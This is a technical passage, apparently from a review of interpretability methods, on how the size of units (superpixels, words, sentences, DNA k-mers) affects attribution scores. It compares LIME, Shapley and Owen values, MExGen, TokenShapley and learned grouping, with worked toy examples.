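Karakaya and Ercetin keep the number of important regions fixed as the regions shrink, as in the middle column. But an object in a photograph covers more regions as they get smaller, so the last column is more realistic and gives a stronger reason to use superpixels. If each query supplied 1 bit, 300 queries could be enough for 300 regions but not for 10,000 pixels.

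However, the last column is calculated as if 500 pixels scattered at random were just as likely to be the important ones as 500 pixels that form an object. If the important pixels are known to form a rectangle in an image of 100 × 100 pixels, there are only about 25.5 million possibilities, and picking the right one takes 25 bits. Superpixels are one way to use the fact that important pixels tend to lie together. A method that searched for rectangles could also use it and, in principle, still find the object's edges to the pixel.

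The number of queries needed also depends on the method. In a simulation with 12 units, of which two mattered, Karakaya and Ercetin compared an exhaustive search over all pairs with two kinds of regression. The search began to succeed at about the number of queries the theory predicts. Lasso, a regression that sets most effects to zero, needed more queries, and ordinary regression needed the most. Some explanations with small units therefore fail because of the regression, even though the queries contain enough information.

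Interactions between units cause a different kind of failure. In another simulation, Karakaya and Ercetin removed all noise and added interactions, which a linear model can't represent. When the interactions were about as strong as the units' separate effects, neither regression they tried could reliably find the right units. Larger units might help, as they did when the toy model's G and C shared a unit, but the simulation doesn't test this.

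### One photograph in different numbers of regions

Karakaya and Ercetin tested the effect of region size using a photograph of an astronaut. In place of a real classifier, they used a formula that summed the brightness of the pixels in a rectangle around the face and added random noise. They divided the photograph into different numbers of superpixels, ran 300 queries for each division and used regression to estimate each superpixel's effect. They measured the correlation between these estimates and the correct answer.

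The correlation was high with far fewer than 150 superpixels, fell quickly as the number approached 150 to 300, and eventually dropped to nearly zero. In a separate illustration with 800 queries, scoring about 60 superpixels was enough to locate the face, but scoring roughly 10,000 pixels separately was not.

This shows that the same budget can produce a useful map with large regions and a useless one with small regions. It is weaker evidence that a limit on information caused the failure. According to the text, the scores came from ridge regression, although a figure caption mentions Lasso. With ridge regression, we would expect trouble near 300 regions anyway, because 300 outputs can't determine more than 300 separate effects without further assumptions.

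A second test on the same photograph supports the theory more directly. Karakaya and Ercetin estimated how much information the queries supplied and compared it with the number of bits the explanation needed. The correlation stayed high until the explanation needed more bits than the queries supplied, then fell sharply.

Neither test measures over-crediting, because the correct scores depend on the regions chosen. Karakaya and Ercetin averaged the pixels' true importance within each superpixel. If half of a superpixel lies on the face, its correct score is ½. An explanation that gives ½ to every pixel in that superpixel then counts as perfect, even though the pixels off the face have no effect.

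To see how much averaging over regions can hide, imagine an image of 10,000 pixels divided into 100 equal regions, with a face that fills exactly half of each of ten regions and touches no others. An explanation that scores those ten regions ½ and the rest 0 has a correlation of 1 with the pixels' true importance averaged over each region, but only 0.69 with the true importance of the individual pixels. If the researchers had measured against individual pixels, the results would probably have been best at an intermediate region size, small enough to follow the outline of the face but large enough for 300 queries to estimate the scores well.

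### Removing sentences instead of words

Deleting words can produce text unlike anything in the model's training data. In *On the Granularity of Explanations in Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability*, Rychener, Renard and colleagues (2020) give the example of a classifier that judges the sentiment of every natural sentence correctly but gives the opposite answer if the verb is missing. Explaining its judgement of "The food was nice" by deleting "was" would show how the classifier handles incomplete sentences rather than natural ones.

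They measured this problem with 10,000 short Wikipedia texts and BERT, a language model that turns a text into a list of numbers. From each text, they removed either one random sentence or as many random words as that sentence contained. Removing words moved the numbers a distance of 8.6 from those for the original text, while removing a sentence moved them 4.1.

In a second test, they trained classifiers to tell altered texts from originals, using four language models and texts from Wikipedia, Amazon, Reddit and the *New York Times*. The classifiers detected five missing words much more easily than a missing sentence, even though the Wikipedia sentences average about 27 words. Missing sentences were almost undetectable with three of the four models. With RoBERTa, they were noticeable but still harder to detect than missing words.

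The way researchers remove a word also affects the result. In one of Delaunay's tests, a model had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Deleting randomly chosen words lowered the probability of the model's original answer by 0.195 on average, while replacing them with a placeholder lowered it by 0.297. Both methods remove the same amount of text, so the unfamiliar placeholder probably caused much of the additional drop.

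Rychener and colleagues then compared two explanation methods on a benchmark where a classifier decides whether a text answers a question, and the correct explanation is the sentence containing the answer. Their own method, GUTEK, removes as few sentences as possible at a time and fits a linear model. LIME removes words, so they summed its word scores within each sentence. The table gives the percentage overlap between the selected sentences and the correct one.

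| Method | Queries | First classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUTEK, sentences | 10 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| LIME, words | 10 | 37.7 | 38.5 |
| LIME, words | 100 | 58.0 | 69.9 |

Rychener and colleagues point out that a typical text in their data has 5 sentences but 138 words. This gives about 34 possible combinations of sentences and 2.8 × 10⁴¹ combinations of words, so 20 queries cover more than half of the sentence combinations but almost none of the word combinations. This comparison exaggerates the difficulty of using words, since a linear model needs only enough queries to estimate each unit's effect. But 10 queries are still too few to estimate the effects of 138 words.

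LIME still performed worse than GUTEK on a sample of the texts even with 1,000 queries, so a shortage of queries can't explain the whole difference. Unnatural text may explain some of the rest. The two methods also choose their altered texts differently, and adding up word scores can favour long sentences, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of unit size.

The test also can't show which words in a sentence the classifier used. In one of the paper's examples, a classifier judged a film review to be negative, and both methods found that the word "worst" was important. Rychener and colleagues note that the sentence explanation also tells the reader that the reviewer meant the worst villain and not the worst screenplay. But this classifier used TF-IDF, which weights words by how often they occur and normally ignores their order, so it probably couldn't represent what "worst" referred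 to. The sentence helps the reader understand the review, but it may give the impression that the classifier used this context too.

Rychener and colleagues suggest that words may work better than sentences for short texts such as tweets, and that paragraphs may work better for long texts whose sentences depend on each other.

### Turning element scores into unit scores

Another way to score a sentence is to score its words and combine the results, as Rychener and colleagues did with LIME. The most common ways to combine word scores are the sum, the mean and the maximum. If one of a sentence's k words scores 1 and the others score 0, the sum and the maximum are both 1, and the mean is 1/k.

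In practice, irrelevant elements rarely score exactly 0. The table shows the results if each scores 0.1, except for one isolated element, which scores 0.2.

| Elements in the unit | Sum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One important, two irrelevant | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1 |
| One important, 19 irrelevant | 2.9 | 0.145 | 1 |
| 20 irrelevant | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| One irrelevant, with a score of 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

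The sum ranks the 20 irrelevant elements above the short unit that contains an important element, because many small errors add up. The mean instead ranks a single irrelevant element above the long unit that contains an important element.

The maximum ranks these four units correctly, but it uses only the highest score in each. A unit with four elements scoring 0.4 each would rank below a unit with one element scoring 0.5. The maximum also favours long units if the errors are random, because a unit with more elements has more chances of a large error.

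If errors are as likely to be negative as positive, they partly cancel in a sum, but the typical size of the total error still grows with the square root of the number of elements. It is about 2.6 times as large for 20 elements as for three, so longer units tend to get more extreme totals. This may have hurt LIME in the sentence test, where long sentences could score highly by chance.

The right rule depends on what we want to know. A sum measures how much a unit's elements contributed in total. PromptExp, which explains how parts of a prompt affect a language model's answer, scores larger parts by adding up their token scores. *TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) does the same for sentences and passages. For Shapley values, this sum generally differs from the score a sentence gets when treated as a single player, as it did for T and G in the toy model.

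A mean measures how concentrated the importance is. Some recent work on DNA averages letter scores over k-mers. The mean and the sum rank k-mers of the same length in the same order, so the choice between them matters only when lengths differ.

A maximum is useful for finding where something important occurs. In *Tokengeist*, Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026) trace a chatbot's statement back to the earlier messages it came from. They score each message by its highest-scoring sentence, so a long message can rank first because of one decisive sentence.

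Whichever rule we choose, combining scores afterwards doesn't reduce the number of queries or make the altered texts more natural, because we still have to compute all the element scores first.

### Tokens and sentences as sources of an answer

Chatbot users often want to know which part of a document an answer came from. Xiao and colleagues argue that scoring whole sentences is too coarse when one sentence contains several facts, and that users may want the source of a single number or name. Their method therefore explains a single token of the answer by scoring individual tokens of the document.

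TokenShapley stores each token of the document with a list of numbers that represents the words before it. To explain a token of the answer, it looks for similar preceding words in the document and predicts the token that followed them. It then uses Shapley values to measure how much each stored token contributes to this prediction, without hiding parts of the document and rerunning the language model.

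This design makes the method fast, but the scores describe a simple search program instead of the language model. A document token can get positive credit only if it is identical to the answer token. If the document uses "twelve" and the answer uses "12", the true source gets no credit.

Xiao and colleagues compared TokenShapley with ContextCite, which hides random sets of sentences and fits a linear model. On Natural Questions, they used F1, which combines precision and recall, to score each method's five highest-ranked sentences against the passage that contained the answer. For summaries of news articles, they removed the highest-ranked sentences and measured how much less likely the model became to write the same summary. Higher numbers are better in every row.

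| Test | TokenShapley | ContextCite, 8 queries | ContextCite, 64 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, F1 | 0.417 | 0.329 | 0.405 |
| News summaries, Llama-3 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 1.38 |
| News summaries, Mistral | 1.33 | 0.91 | 1.48 |

With 256 queries, ContextCite reached 0.412 on Natural Questions, almost the same as TokenShapley. On the news summaries, ContextCite did better with 64 queries and worse with eight. Xiao and colleagues point out that ContextCite directly optimises the measure they used for the summaries. The two methods differ in much more than unit size, so these results don't show that tokens are better or worse units than sentences.

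TokenShapley had a clearer lead on two tests where people had marked important words in an answer and the passage each came from. With Llama-3, it found the right passage for 92.5% of examples in the first test and 82.2% in the second, compared with 83.9% and 70.8% for a method based on the similarity of the model's internal representations. But both tests count a result as correct if the method finds the right passage, even if it credits the wrong words within it. These results therefore support using small units in the answer, but not the claim that token scores locate the source more precisely.

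Tang and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by changing only the size of the source units in each method. They tested the methods on 62 statements from ConFETTI and 60 from TauBench, two sets of conversations, and again used F1 to measure how well each method found the correct links between messages.

Whether words or sentences worked better depended on the method. A method that averages a language model's attention (the weights it gives to earlier tokens) did better with sentences, by 0.16 on ConFETTI and 0.13 on TauBench. AT2, which learns how to weight the attention, improved by 0.11 with sentences on ConFETTI but had mixed results on TauBench. AttnTrace, which repeatedly samples parts of the conversation, did better with words. On TauBench, its F1 rose by 0.07, and it found 28 percentage points more of the original sources.

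Tang and colleagues say sentences have an advantage because attention often concentrates on punctuation and common words. When each word is a unit, a single comma with high attention can give a whole message a high score, whereas in a sentence the comma contributes only part of the total. They describe this as averaging out the spikes in attention, but their method sums attention over each sentence, which may also have favoured long sentences.

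For AttnTrace, the paper suggests that using words gives the sampling finer control over which parts of the conversation it includes. But using words required many more runs of the model, which the paper considers impractical for long conversations. The samples are small, and the paper gives no margins of error for this comparison. It evaluated links between messages, so its results can't show whether the methods credited the right words within a sentence.

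### Words and pieces of words

The models in Delaunay's study split some words, such as the blood pressure reading "68/40", into several tokens. Scoring whole words makes the explanation easier to read, but it could hide which tokens the model relied on.

Delaunay tested this on 100 texts with a 0.8-billion-parameter model. The main measures were how far the probability of the model's answer fell after removing the highest-ranked units, and how much of it remained when only those units were left. Scores for tokens and words differed by no more than 0.03 for any ranking method. Replacing words with a placeholder instead of deleting them had a larger effect. On one task, it reduced KernelSHAP's score on the first measure from 0.658 to 0.584.

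The difference is probably small because many common words are single tokens, so the two sets of units are largely the same. The result supports scoring whole words in ordinary text, but it is weaker evidence for doing so in text with many long technical terms or numbers, where words and tokens differ more.

### Overlapping k-mer tokens

Some DNA models read overlapping k-mers as tokens, which makes it harder to hide or change one unit at a time. With 3-mers, the sequence TATGCAAT becomes TAT, ATG, TGC, GCA, CAA and AAT. The fourth base, G, appears in three of these tokens. If it mutates to T, all three change, and the list becomes TAT, ATT, TTC, TCA, CAA and AAT.

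Hiding only the token TGC hides none of its letters, because the T and the G also appear in ATG, and the C also appears in GCA. A model that can read letters from any token would give the same output, and TGC would seem irrelevant even though it contains the entire core. To hide the G, we have to hide all three tokens that contain it. This hides only the G, since every other letter still appears in another token. With 6-mers, hiding one letter in the middle of a long sequence means hiding six tokens.

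Changing a single token causes a different problem. If we replace TGC with TTC but leave ATG and GCA unchanged, the neighbouring tokens still have a G where the new token has a T. No DNA sequence could produce this list, so we may learn little from the model's response about how it treats real DNA.

Some explanations score tokens and then use those scores to score individual letters. If a letter's score is the sum of the scores of all tokens that contain it, letters near the ends of the sequence tend to score lower because fewer tokens contain them. For example, if every overlapping 3-mer has a score of 1, the first letter gets 1, the second gets 2 and letters in the middle get 3. Taking the mean instead of the sum removes this difference.

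Averaging doesn't prevent over-crediting, however. Suppose the model detects whether any token contains GC. The tokens TGC and GCA are equally useful, so each has a Shapley value of ½, and all other tokens have 0. If each letter gets the mean score of the tokens that contain it, the G and the C get ⅓ each. The T before them and the A after them get ⅙ each, although neither affects the output.

We can avoid this by treating the letters as units, even though the model takes tokens as input. We then change one letter of the DNA sequence at a time and rebuild all the tokens. Changing the T in third place to A turns TAT, ATG and TGC into TAA, AAG and AGC, but the output is still 1 because AGC and GCA both contain GC. Changing the G or the C lowers the output to 0.

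It is important to replace the letter rather than delete it, especially if the tokens don't overlap. Deleting the first letter of TATGCAAT would turn the 2-mers TA, TG, CA and AT into AT, GC, AA and a leftover T. Every token would be different, so we couldn't tell whether a change in the output came from losing the letter or from the shift in the tokens after it.

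## Ways to score groups without crediting every member

Changing one letter at a time can also show which members of a unit are responsible for its score. More complex methods divide the score by a fixed rule, compare units of several sizes, or let a model learn which elements to group.

### Replacing one member at a time

We can find which members of a unit contribute to its score by replacing each member in turn, scoring the unit again and recording the drop. For TGCA in the toy model, the drop is 1 for the G and the C and 0 for the T and the A, so the two irrelevant letters get no credit. The test needs only four extra scores, one for each letter.

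The drops show which letters the output depends on, but they don't divide the score among them. The drops for the G and the C add up to 2, because the unit loses its whole score of 1 if either is missing. If either letter were enough on its own, both drops would be 0, and the unit would seem to contain no important letters.

One more run can catch the second mistake. We take all the letters that caused no drop in the score when replaced individually, and replace them together. If the score stays the same, the remaining letters are enough to produce it. If it falls, some of the replaced letters matter in combination, even though none seemed to matter alone.

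Comparing the total of the drops with the unit's score does not reliably show how the letters interact. A total above the score suggests letters that depend on each other, and a total below it suggests letters that can replace each other, but the two effects can cancel out. Suppose half of a unit's score requires two letters together, and the other half requires either of two others. The drops are ½, ½, 0 and 0, which add up to exactly the unit's score.

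Testing every combination of changes would show which letters matter, but it quickly becomes impractical. A six-letter unit has 18 possible changes to one letter, 135 to two letters and 4,095 in total. For a 12-letter unit, the total is almost 17 million. According to *Visualizing complex feature interactions and feature sharing in genomic deep neural networks*, this is why mutating single bases fails to find higher-order interactions.

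*Sequence-based modeling of low-affinity transcription factor–DNA binding through deep learning* examined four ways of scoring individual nucleotides and found single replacements less sensitive to training settings and model architecture. This is useful when a researcher has to choose which of several equally accurate models to explain. But the scores can still be wrong, because single replacements would miss interchangeable letters in every model.

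### Dividing the score with the Owen value

The Owen value, which the game theorist Guillermo Owen introduced in 1977, divides a unit's score among its members. Like the Shapley value, it averages what each player adds on joining. But it uses only the orders in which the members of each unit join one right after another, with nobody from another unit in between:

Owen value of i = average over these orders of [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

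The members' values always add up to the score that groupShapley gives their unit.

In the toy model's unit TGC, G and C each get ½ and T gets 0, whereas an even split would give each letter ⅓.

The table compares the methods for a unit with three members, a, b and c, where c never has any effect.

| How the model uses the unit | Unit's score | Even split | Drops after single replacements | Owen values |
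|---|---|---|---|---|
| It needs both a and b | 1 | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 1, 1, 0 | ½, ½, 0 |
| It needs either a or b | 1 | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0, 0, 0 | ½, ½, 0 |
| a and b add ½ each | 1 | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | ½, ½, 0 | ½, ½, 0 |
| a adds 1 and b subtracts 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, −1, 0 | 1, −1, 0 |

The Owen values are the same in the first three rows, so they can't show whether a and b are both needed. The drops can, although they give neither letter credit when either one is enough. Reporting both measures requires no extra runs, because an exact calculation of the Owen value already includes the runs with one member missing.

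When a boundary splits the core, the Owen value still depends on where the boundary is. Suppose the model needs T, G and C, and the units are TG and CA. Each unit scores ½. C gets all of its unit's ½ and the irrelevant A correctly gets 0, while T and G get ¼ each. Credit within the core is therefore uneven, even though all three letters are equally necessary and would have ordinary Shapley values of ⅓ each.

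This problem disappears under the two conditions that make groupShapley equal to the sum of the members' scores. Jullum and colleagues prove that each element's ordinary Shapley value then depends only on its own unit. It therefore makes no difference whether elements from other units join between that unit's members, so the Owen and Shapley values are equal.

The Owen value also takes much less computation than the ordinary Shapley value. With 50 elements in five units of ten, the exact Owen formula for one element has 2⁴ × 2⁹, or 8,192, terms, while the Shapley formula has 2⁴⁹, or about 563 trillion. The number of terms in the Owen formula still doubles with each element added to the unit, so exact division works for a short motif but not for a superpixel with hundreds of pixels.

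### Crediting the letters that match

Some models let us divide a unit's credit without hiding anything. A *gapped k-mer* is a pattern in which some positions may hold any letter, such as a G and a T with any letter between them. A gapped k-mer support vector machine classifies a DNA sequence by counting how many such patterns the sequence shares with selected training examples, called support vectors. It then adds up these similarities, with positive weights for examples of one class and negative weights for the other.

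*GkmExplain* (Shrikumar, Prakash and Kundaje, 2019) traces each similarity between a training example and a new sequence back to the positions where they match. If the training example has AGCT where the new sequence has TGCA, the new sequence's G and C can get credit for the match, but its T and A can't.

The method doesn't depend on replacing letters one at a time. Shrikumar and colleagues warn that such replacements can mislead when the model applies a further non-linear function to the similarities. For example, if that function levels off, replacing one letter in a sequence with many matches barely changes the output, even though the letter helped reach that level.

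Irrelevant letters can still get credit when they happen to match an example. A simple model can show how much. Each positive example is a four-letter sequence with GC in the middle and a random letter on either side, and each negative example is four random letters. The similarity of two sequences is the number of pairs of positions at which they have the same letters. The model's output for a sequence is its average similarity to the positive examples minus its average similarity to the negative ones.

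We can also explain the output for TGCA by giving each letter in a matching pair half of that pair's credit. The G and the C get 21/32 each, and the T and the A get 6/32 each. A quarter of the positive examples happen to have a T in first place, where it forms matching pairs with the G and the C and gets half of each pair's credit. Replacing the T or the A with any other letter wouldn't change the output, yet together they get 2/9 of the credit, compared with half under an even split. Real models use longer patterns and different weights, so their shares will differ.

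Combining the explanations of many sequences can remove some of this misplaced credit. *Conservation of regulatory elements with highly diverged sequences across large evolutionary distances* used GkmExplain to score nucleotides and MoDISco to find motifs in the scores, then trimmed edge positions with an information content below 0.5. *Information content* measures how consistent the letter at a position is across sequences, from 0 bits if all four letters are equally common to 2 bits if the letter is always the same. Irrelevant neighbours vary from one sequence to the next, so trimming should remove them.

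It can also remove real but weak preferences. If an edge position has a C in 60% of the sequences and the other three letters are equally common in the rest, its information content is only about 0.4 bits.

GkmExplain is still in use, and *mLS-GKM* (Howard and Harmston, 2026) reduces the memory it needs. The original program stores a separate contribution for each position and support vector before adding them up. The new version keeps a running total instead, which gives identical scores and cut peak memory from 1.34 GB to 460 MB in one test. Howard and Harmston also planted three motifs of seven to nine letters in artificial DNA and found all three from the scores. They don't report how much credit went to letters outside the motifs.

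### Comparing a phrase with its parts

Another way to locate the credit is to score a unit and its parts separately. Jin, Wei and colleagues developed this idea for text in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (2019). In text, the meaning of a phrase often differs from the combined meanings of its words.

Their example is the phrase "not interesting" in a sentence that a model classifies as negative. Removing "interesting" makes the sentence less negative, so a method that hides one word at a time gives "interesting" a negative score. A hierarchy can show that "interesting" is positive by itself and that adding "not" reverses it. With invented numbers, suppose "interesting" scores 2, "not" scores −0.5 and the phrase scores −2. The separate scores add up to 1.5, so combining the two words contributes −2 − 1.5, or −3.5.

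For this subtraction to make sense, the score of "interesting" must not already include the effect of "not". Jin and colleagues therefore use a language model to sample different words around the phrase p, and measure its average effect:

φ(p) = average over sampled neighbours of [ output with p − output with p masked ]

This takes many runs of the model. If we combine a 20-word sentence two parts at a time, the hierarchy has 39 units, including the single words. With 20 samples per unit and two runs per sample, that makes 1,560 runs. Averaging also changes what the score measures, from a phrase's effect in one sentence to its effect with different words around it.

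We can score each unit by showing the toy model only that unit. TGCA and GC both score 1, while T, G, C and A each score 0. The credit therefore belongs to the combination of G and C, and adding T and A contributes nothing.

But the hierarchy must contain GC as a unit. If it splits TGCA into TG and CA, both halves score 0. We then learn that something in one half depends on something in the other, but not which letters are involved. Scoring every run of adjacent elements would avoid this, but it means scoring 10 runs for four letters and 210 for 20 words. Even then, if an irrelevant letter lies between the two letters of a core, every run that contains the whole core also contains that letter.

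Nguyen and colleagues suggest building a hierarchy into FLAN. They haven't tested it. Each amino acid would first get its own vector, as in the existing model. A second set of networks would process small groups of k amino acids, and only then would the model add everything up:

f(x) = ψ( sum over groups of ρ( sum of φ(xᵢ) over the group's members ) )

Here φ processes one amino acid, ρ processes the total for a group, and ψ makes the prediction. The explanation could then show which parts of a protein matter for binding and which amino acids matter within each part. The model would also build each group's vector from single amino acids, which might avoid the loss of accuracy that Nguyen and colleagues saw with 3-mers.

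However, scores within a group would be no more reliable than FLAN's current scores, because ρ could cancel the long vector of an irrelevant amino acid, as ψ can now. A hierarchical FLAN would therefore still need a replacement test within each group.

### Starting with sentences and refining the best ones

Scoring every level is wasteful if most of a text is irrelevant. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents MExGen, a method that starts with large units and splits only the highest-scoring ones. The simplest version drops one unit at a time and measures how much the model's answer changes, using either the original answer's probability or its similarity to the new answer.

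Suppose a document has 20 sentences of 25 words each. Dropping each word once takes 500 runs. We could instead drop each sentence once, which takes 20 runs, and then split the two highest-scoring sentences into words. The second round drops each of those 50 words and each of the 18 remaining sentences, which takes 68 runs, for a total of 88. The final explanation has word scores for the two sentences where they are likely to matter and sentence scores for the other 18.

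Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared MExGen with PartitionSHAP, which divides a text into spans and gives every token in a span the same score. They removed the highest-ranked units until 20% of the tokens were gone, and measured the area under the curve of changes in the answer. All three versions of MExGen did better than PartitionSHAP for seven of the eight combinations of model and dataset. When Llama-3 answered questions about short texts, the simplest version scored 54.9 and PartitionSHAP 38.5. The exception was Flan-UL2 summarising news articles, where the simplest version scored 32.1 and PartitionSHAP 33.2.

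This test counts tokens rather than units, so it penalizes explanations that credit irrelevant words. If an explanation highlights a 25-word sentence because of one decisive word, removing the sentence uses up 25 words of the budget. But the methods also estimate scores differently, so unit size can't explain the whole gap.

The first round can discard a unit that should have been split. Suppose we ask a model to rate a restaurant from a review that includes the sentence "The food was superb but the service was appalling." The first half raises the rating by 2 and the second lowers it by 2, so dropping the whole sentence doesn't change the rating, and the sentence scores 0.

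MExGen rescales the scores so that the highest is 1 and the lowest is −1, then splits units whose scores exceed a threshold, up to a maximum number. If two other sentences score 0.5 and 0.3, their rescaled scores are 1 and 0.2, and the sentence about food and service gets −1. That sentence therefore ranks last and stays whole, even though it contains the two most influential phrases in the review.

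A sentence with a large negative effect also ranks last under this rule. Two sentences that contain the same necessary fact can rank last too, since dropping either one alone changes nothing. MExGen's other versions sometimes drop several units together, which can reveal this duplication, and users can also choose which units to split. To look for cancellation, we could drop each half of each of the 18 unsplit sentences, one at a time. That takes 36 more runs and works if the opposing phrases are in different halves.

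Effects can cancel across a dataset as well as within a sentence. *Refining sequence-to-expression modelling with chromatin accessibility* gives each k-mer the mean score of its letters, then averages over all the places where the k-mer occurs. For 6-mers, it does this once with only the positive scores and once with all scores. A 6-mer that scores 1 in half of its occurrences and −1 in the other half would get 1 in the first analysis and 0 in the second. A reader who saw only one of these averages could not tell that the 6-mer's effect depends on context.

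### Letting the model choose its groups

A model can also learn which elements to group. You et al. turn an existing network into a self-attributing model by adding a group generator and a selector. The generator scores the patches of an image (or the tokens of a text) several times, and each time groups the top-scoring 20%. The original network, which stays unchanged, makes a separate prediction from each group with everything else blanked out. The selector weights these predictions, some by exactly zero, and the model adds them up. Only the generator and the selector need training, and they learn from the correct labels for whole images, without examples of good groups.

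The table gives the share of wrong predictions and the overlap between the groups and the objects for ImageNet-S, a set of photographs with outlined objects.

| Model | Error | Overlap with the object |
|---|---|---|
| Original network, whole image | 0.097 | – |
| Sum-of-Parts | 0.267 | 0.630 |
| One group made of LIME's top 20% | 0.327 | 0.360 |
| BagNet | 0.501 | 0.314 |

Sum-of-Parts made about half as many errors as BagNet, but almost three times as many as the vision transformer it started from. Part of its lead over BagNet may come from that transformer rather than from learned groups. The LIME version is a closer comparison because it used the same network and the same number of runs. Sum-of-Parts lost less accuracy on a task with written passages, where its error was 0.366, compared with 0.318 for the original network.

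Making these predictions takes up to 20 runs per image. Accuracy stopped improving at five groups, so a quarter of the runs would be enough. Using only two groups raised the error by six percentage points. Five non-overlapping groups, each containing 20% of the image, would cover all of it.

Each group has a fixed size, however little of the image the network uses. In an image with 196 patches, a group contains 39. If the network used only one of them, the other 38 (97% of the group) would be irrelevant. A group covers about nine times as many pixels as one of BagNet's largest patches, though the group's patches can be scattered across the image.

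The overlap of 0.630 suggests that the groups often follow objects, but it doesn't show that the network used every patch in them. The groups also contain a lot of background. You et al. report that objects made up 64.9% of the groups for correct predictions and 57.3% for incorrect ones. A replacement test could show which patches matter, and would take 195 runs for five groups of 39 patches.

Smaller groups would also help. When You and colleagues shrank the groups below 20% without retraining, their model's error rose more slowly than that of the other self-attributing models they tested. A user could therefore shrink the groups for a particular image until the prediction started to change.

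Learned groups carry another risk. The generator uses the whole image to form them, so it could in principle identify the object and encode its class in the groups' shapes. The prediction would then depend on patches that aren't in any group. To check, You and colleagues trained another network to predict the class from the shapes alone. Its accuracy was 0.10%, no better than chance, compared with 13.40% for groups from one of the post-hoc methods. The shapes are therefore unlikely to encode the class, although patches outside a group can still affect which patches the generator puts in it.

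For some questions, a group's score is enough. You et al. used the method to study how a network estimates properties of the universe from maps of matter. Voids, which are large empty regions, contributed 50.7% on average to predictions of how much matter there is, and dense clusters contributed 34.0%. Cosmologists who want to know which kind of structure matters more don't need a separate score for every pixel in a void.

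### How people read a highlighted unit

Whether a group score misleads anyone depends partly on how people read the display. Monteiro Paes and colleagues surveyed 88 machine-learning practitioners at a technology company. Each participant saw news articles with a model's summaries, with spans of the articles coloured by score, and then compared pairs of explanations.

When asked which explanation better showed how the model had produced the summary, 57% of participants chose the version based on the similarity of the summaries, and 35% chose the one based on probabilities. When asked which they preferred, 64% chose the similarity version and 31% the probability version. They also rated one of MExGen's scoring methods above another that did about equally well in the automated tests.

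The study measured how faithful the explanations seemed, which Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge may differ from how faithful they were. A person can also prefer a highlighted phrase but wrongly conclude that every word in it mattered.

A more direct test would ask people to predict the effect of changing one member of a unit. We could show some participants TGCA in a single colour and others the same letters inside an outline, then ask which single-letter changes would lower the output. If those who saw the colour chose the T as often as the G, and those who saw the outline said they couldn't tell, then changing the display would prevent some over-crediting without extra runs of the model.
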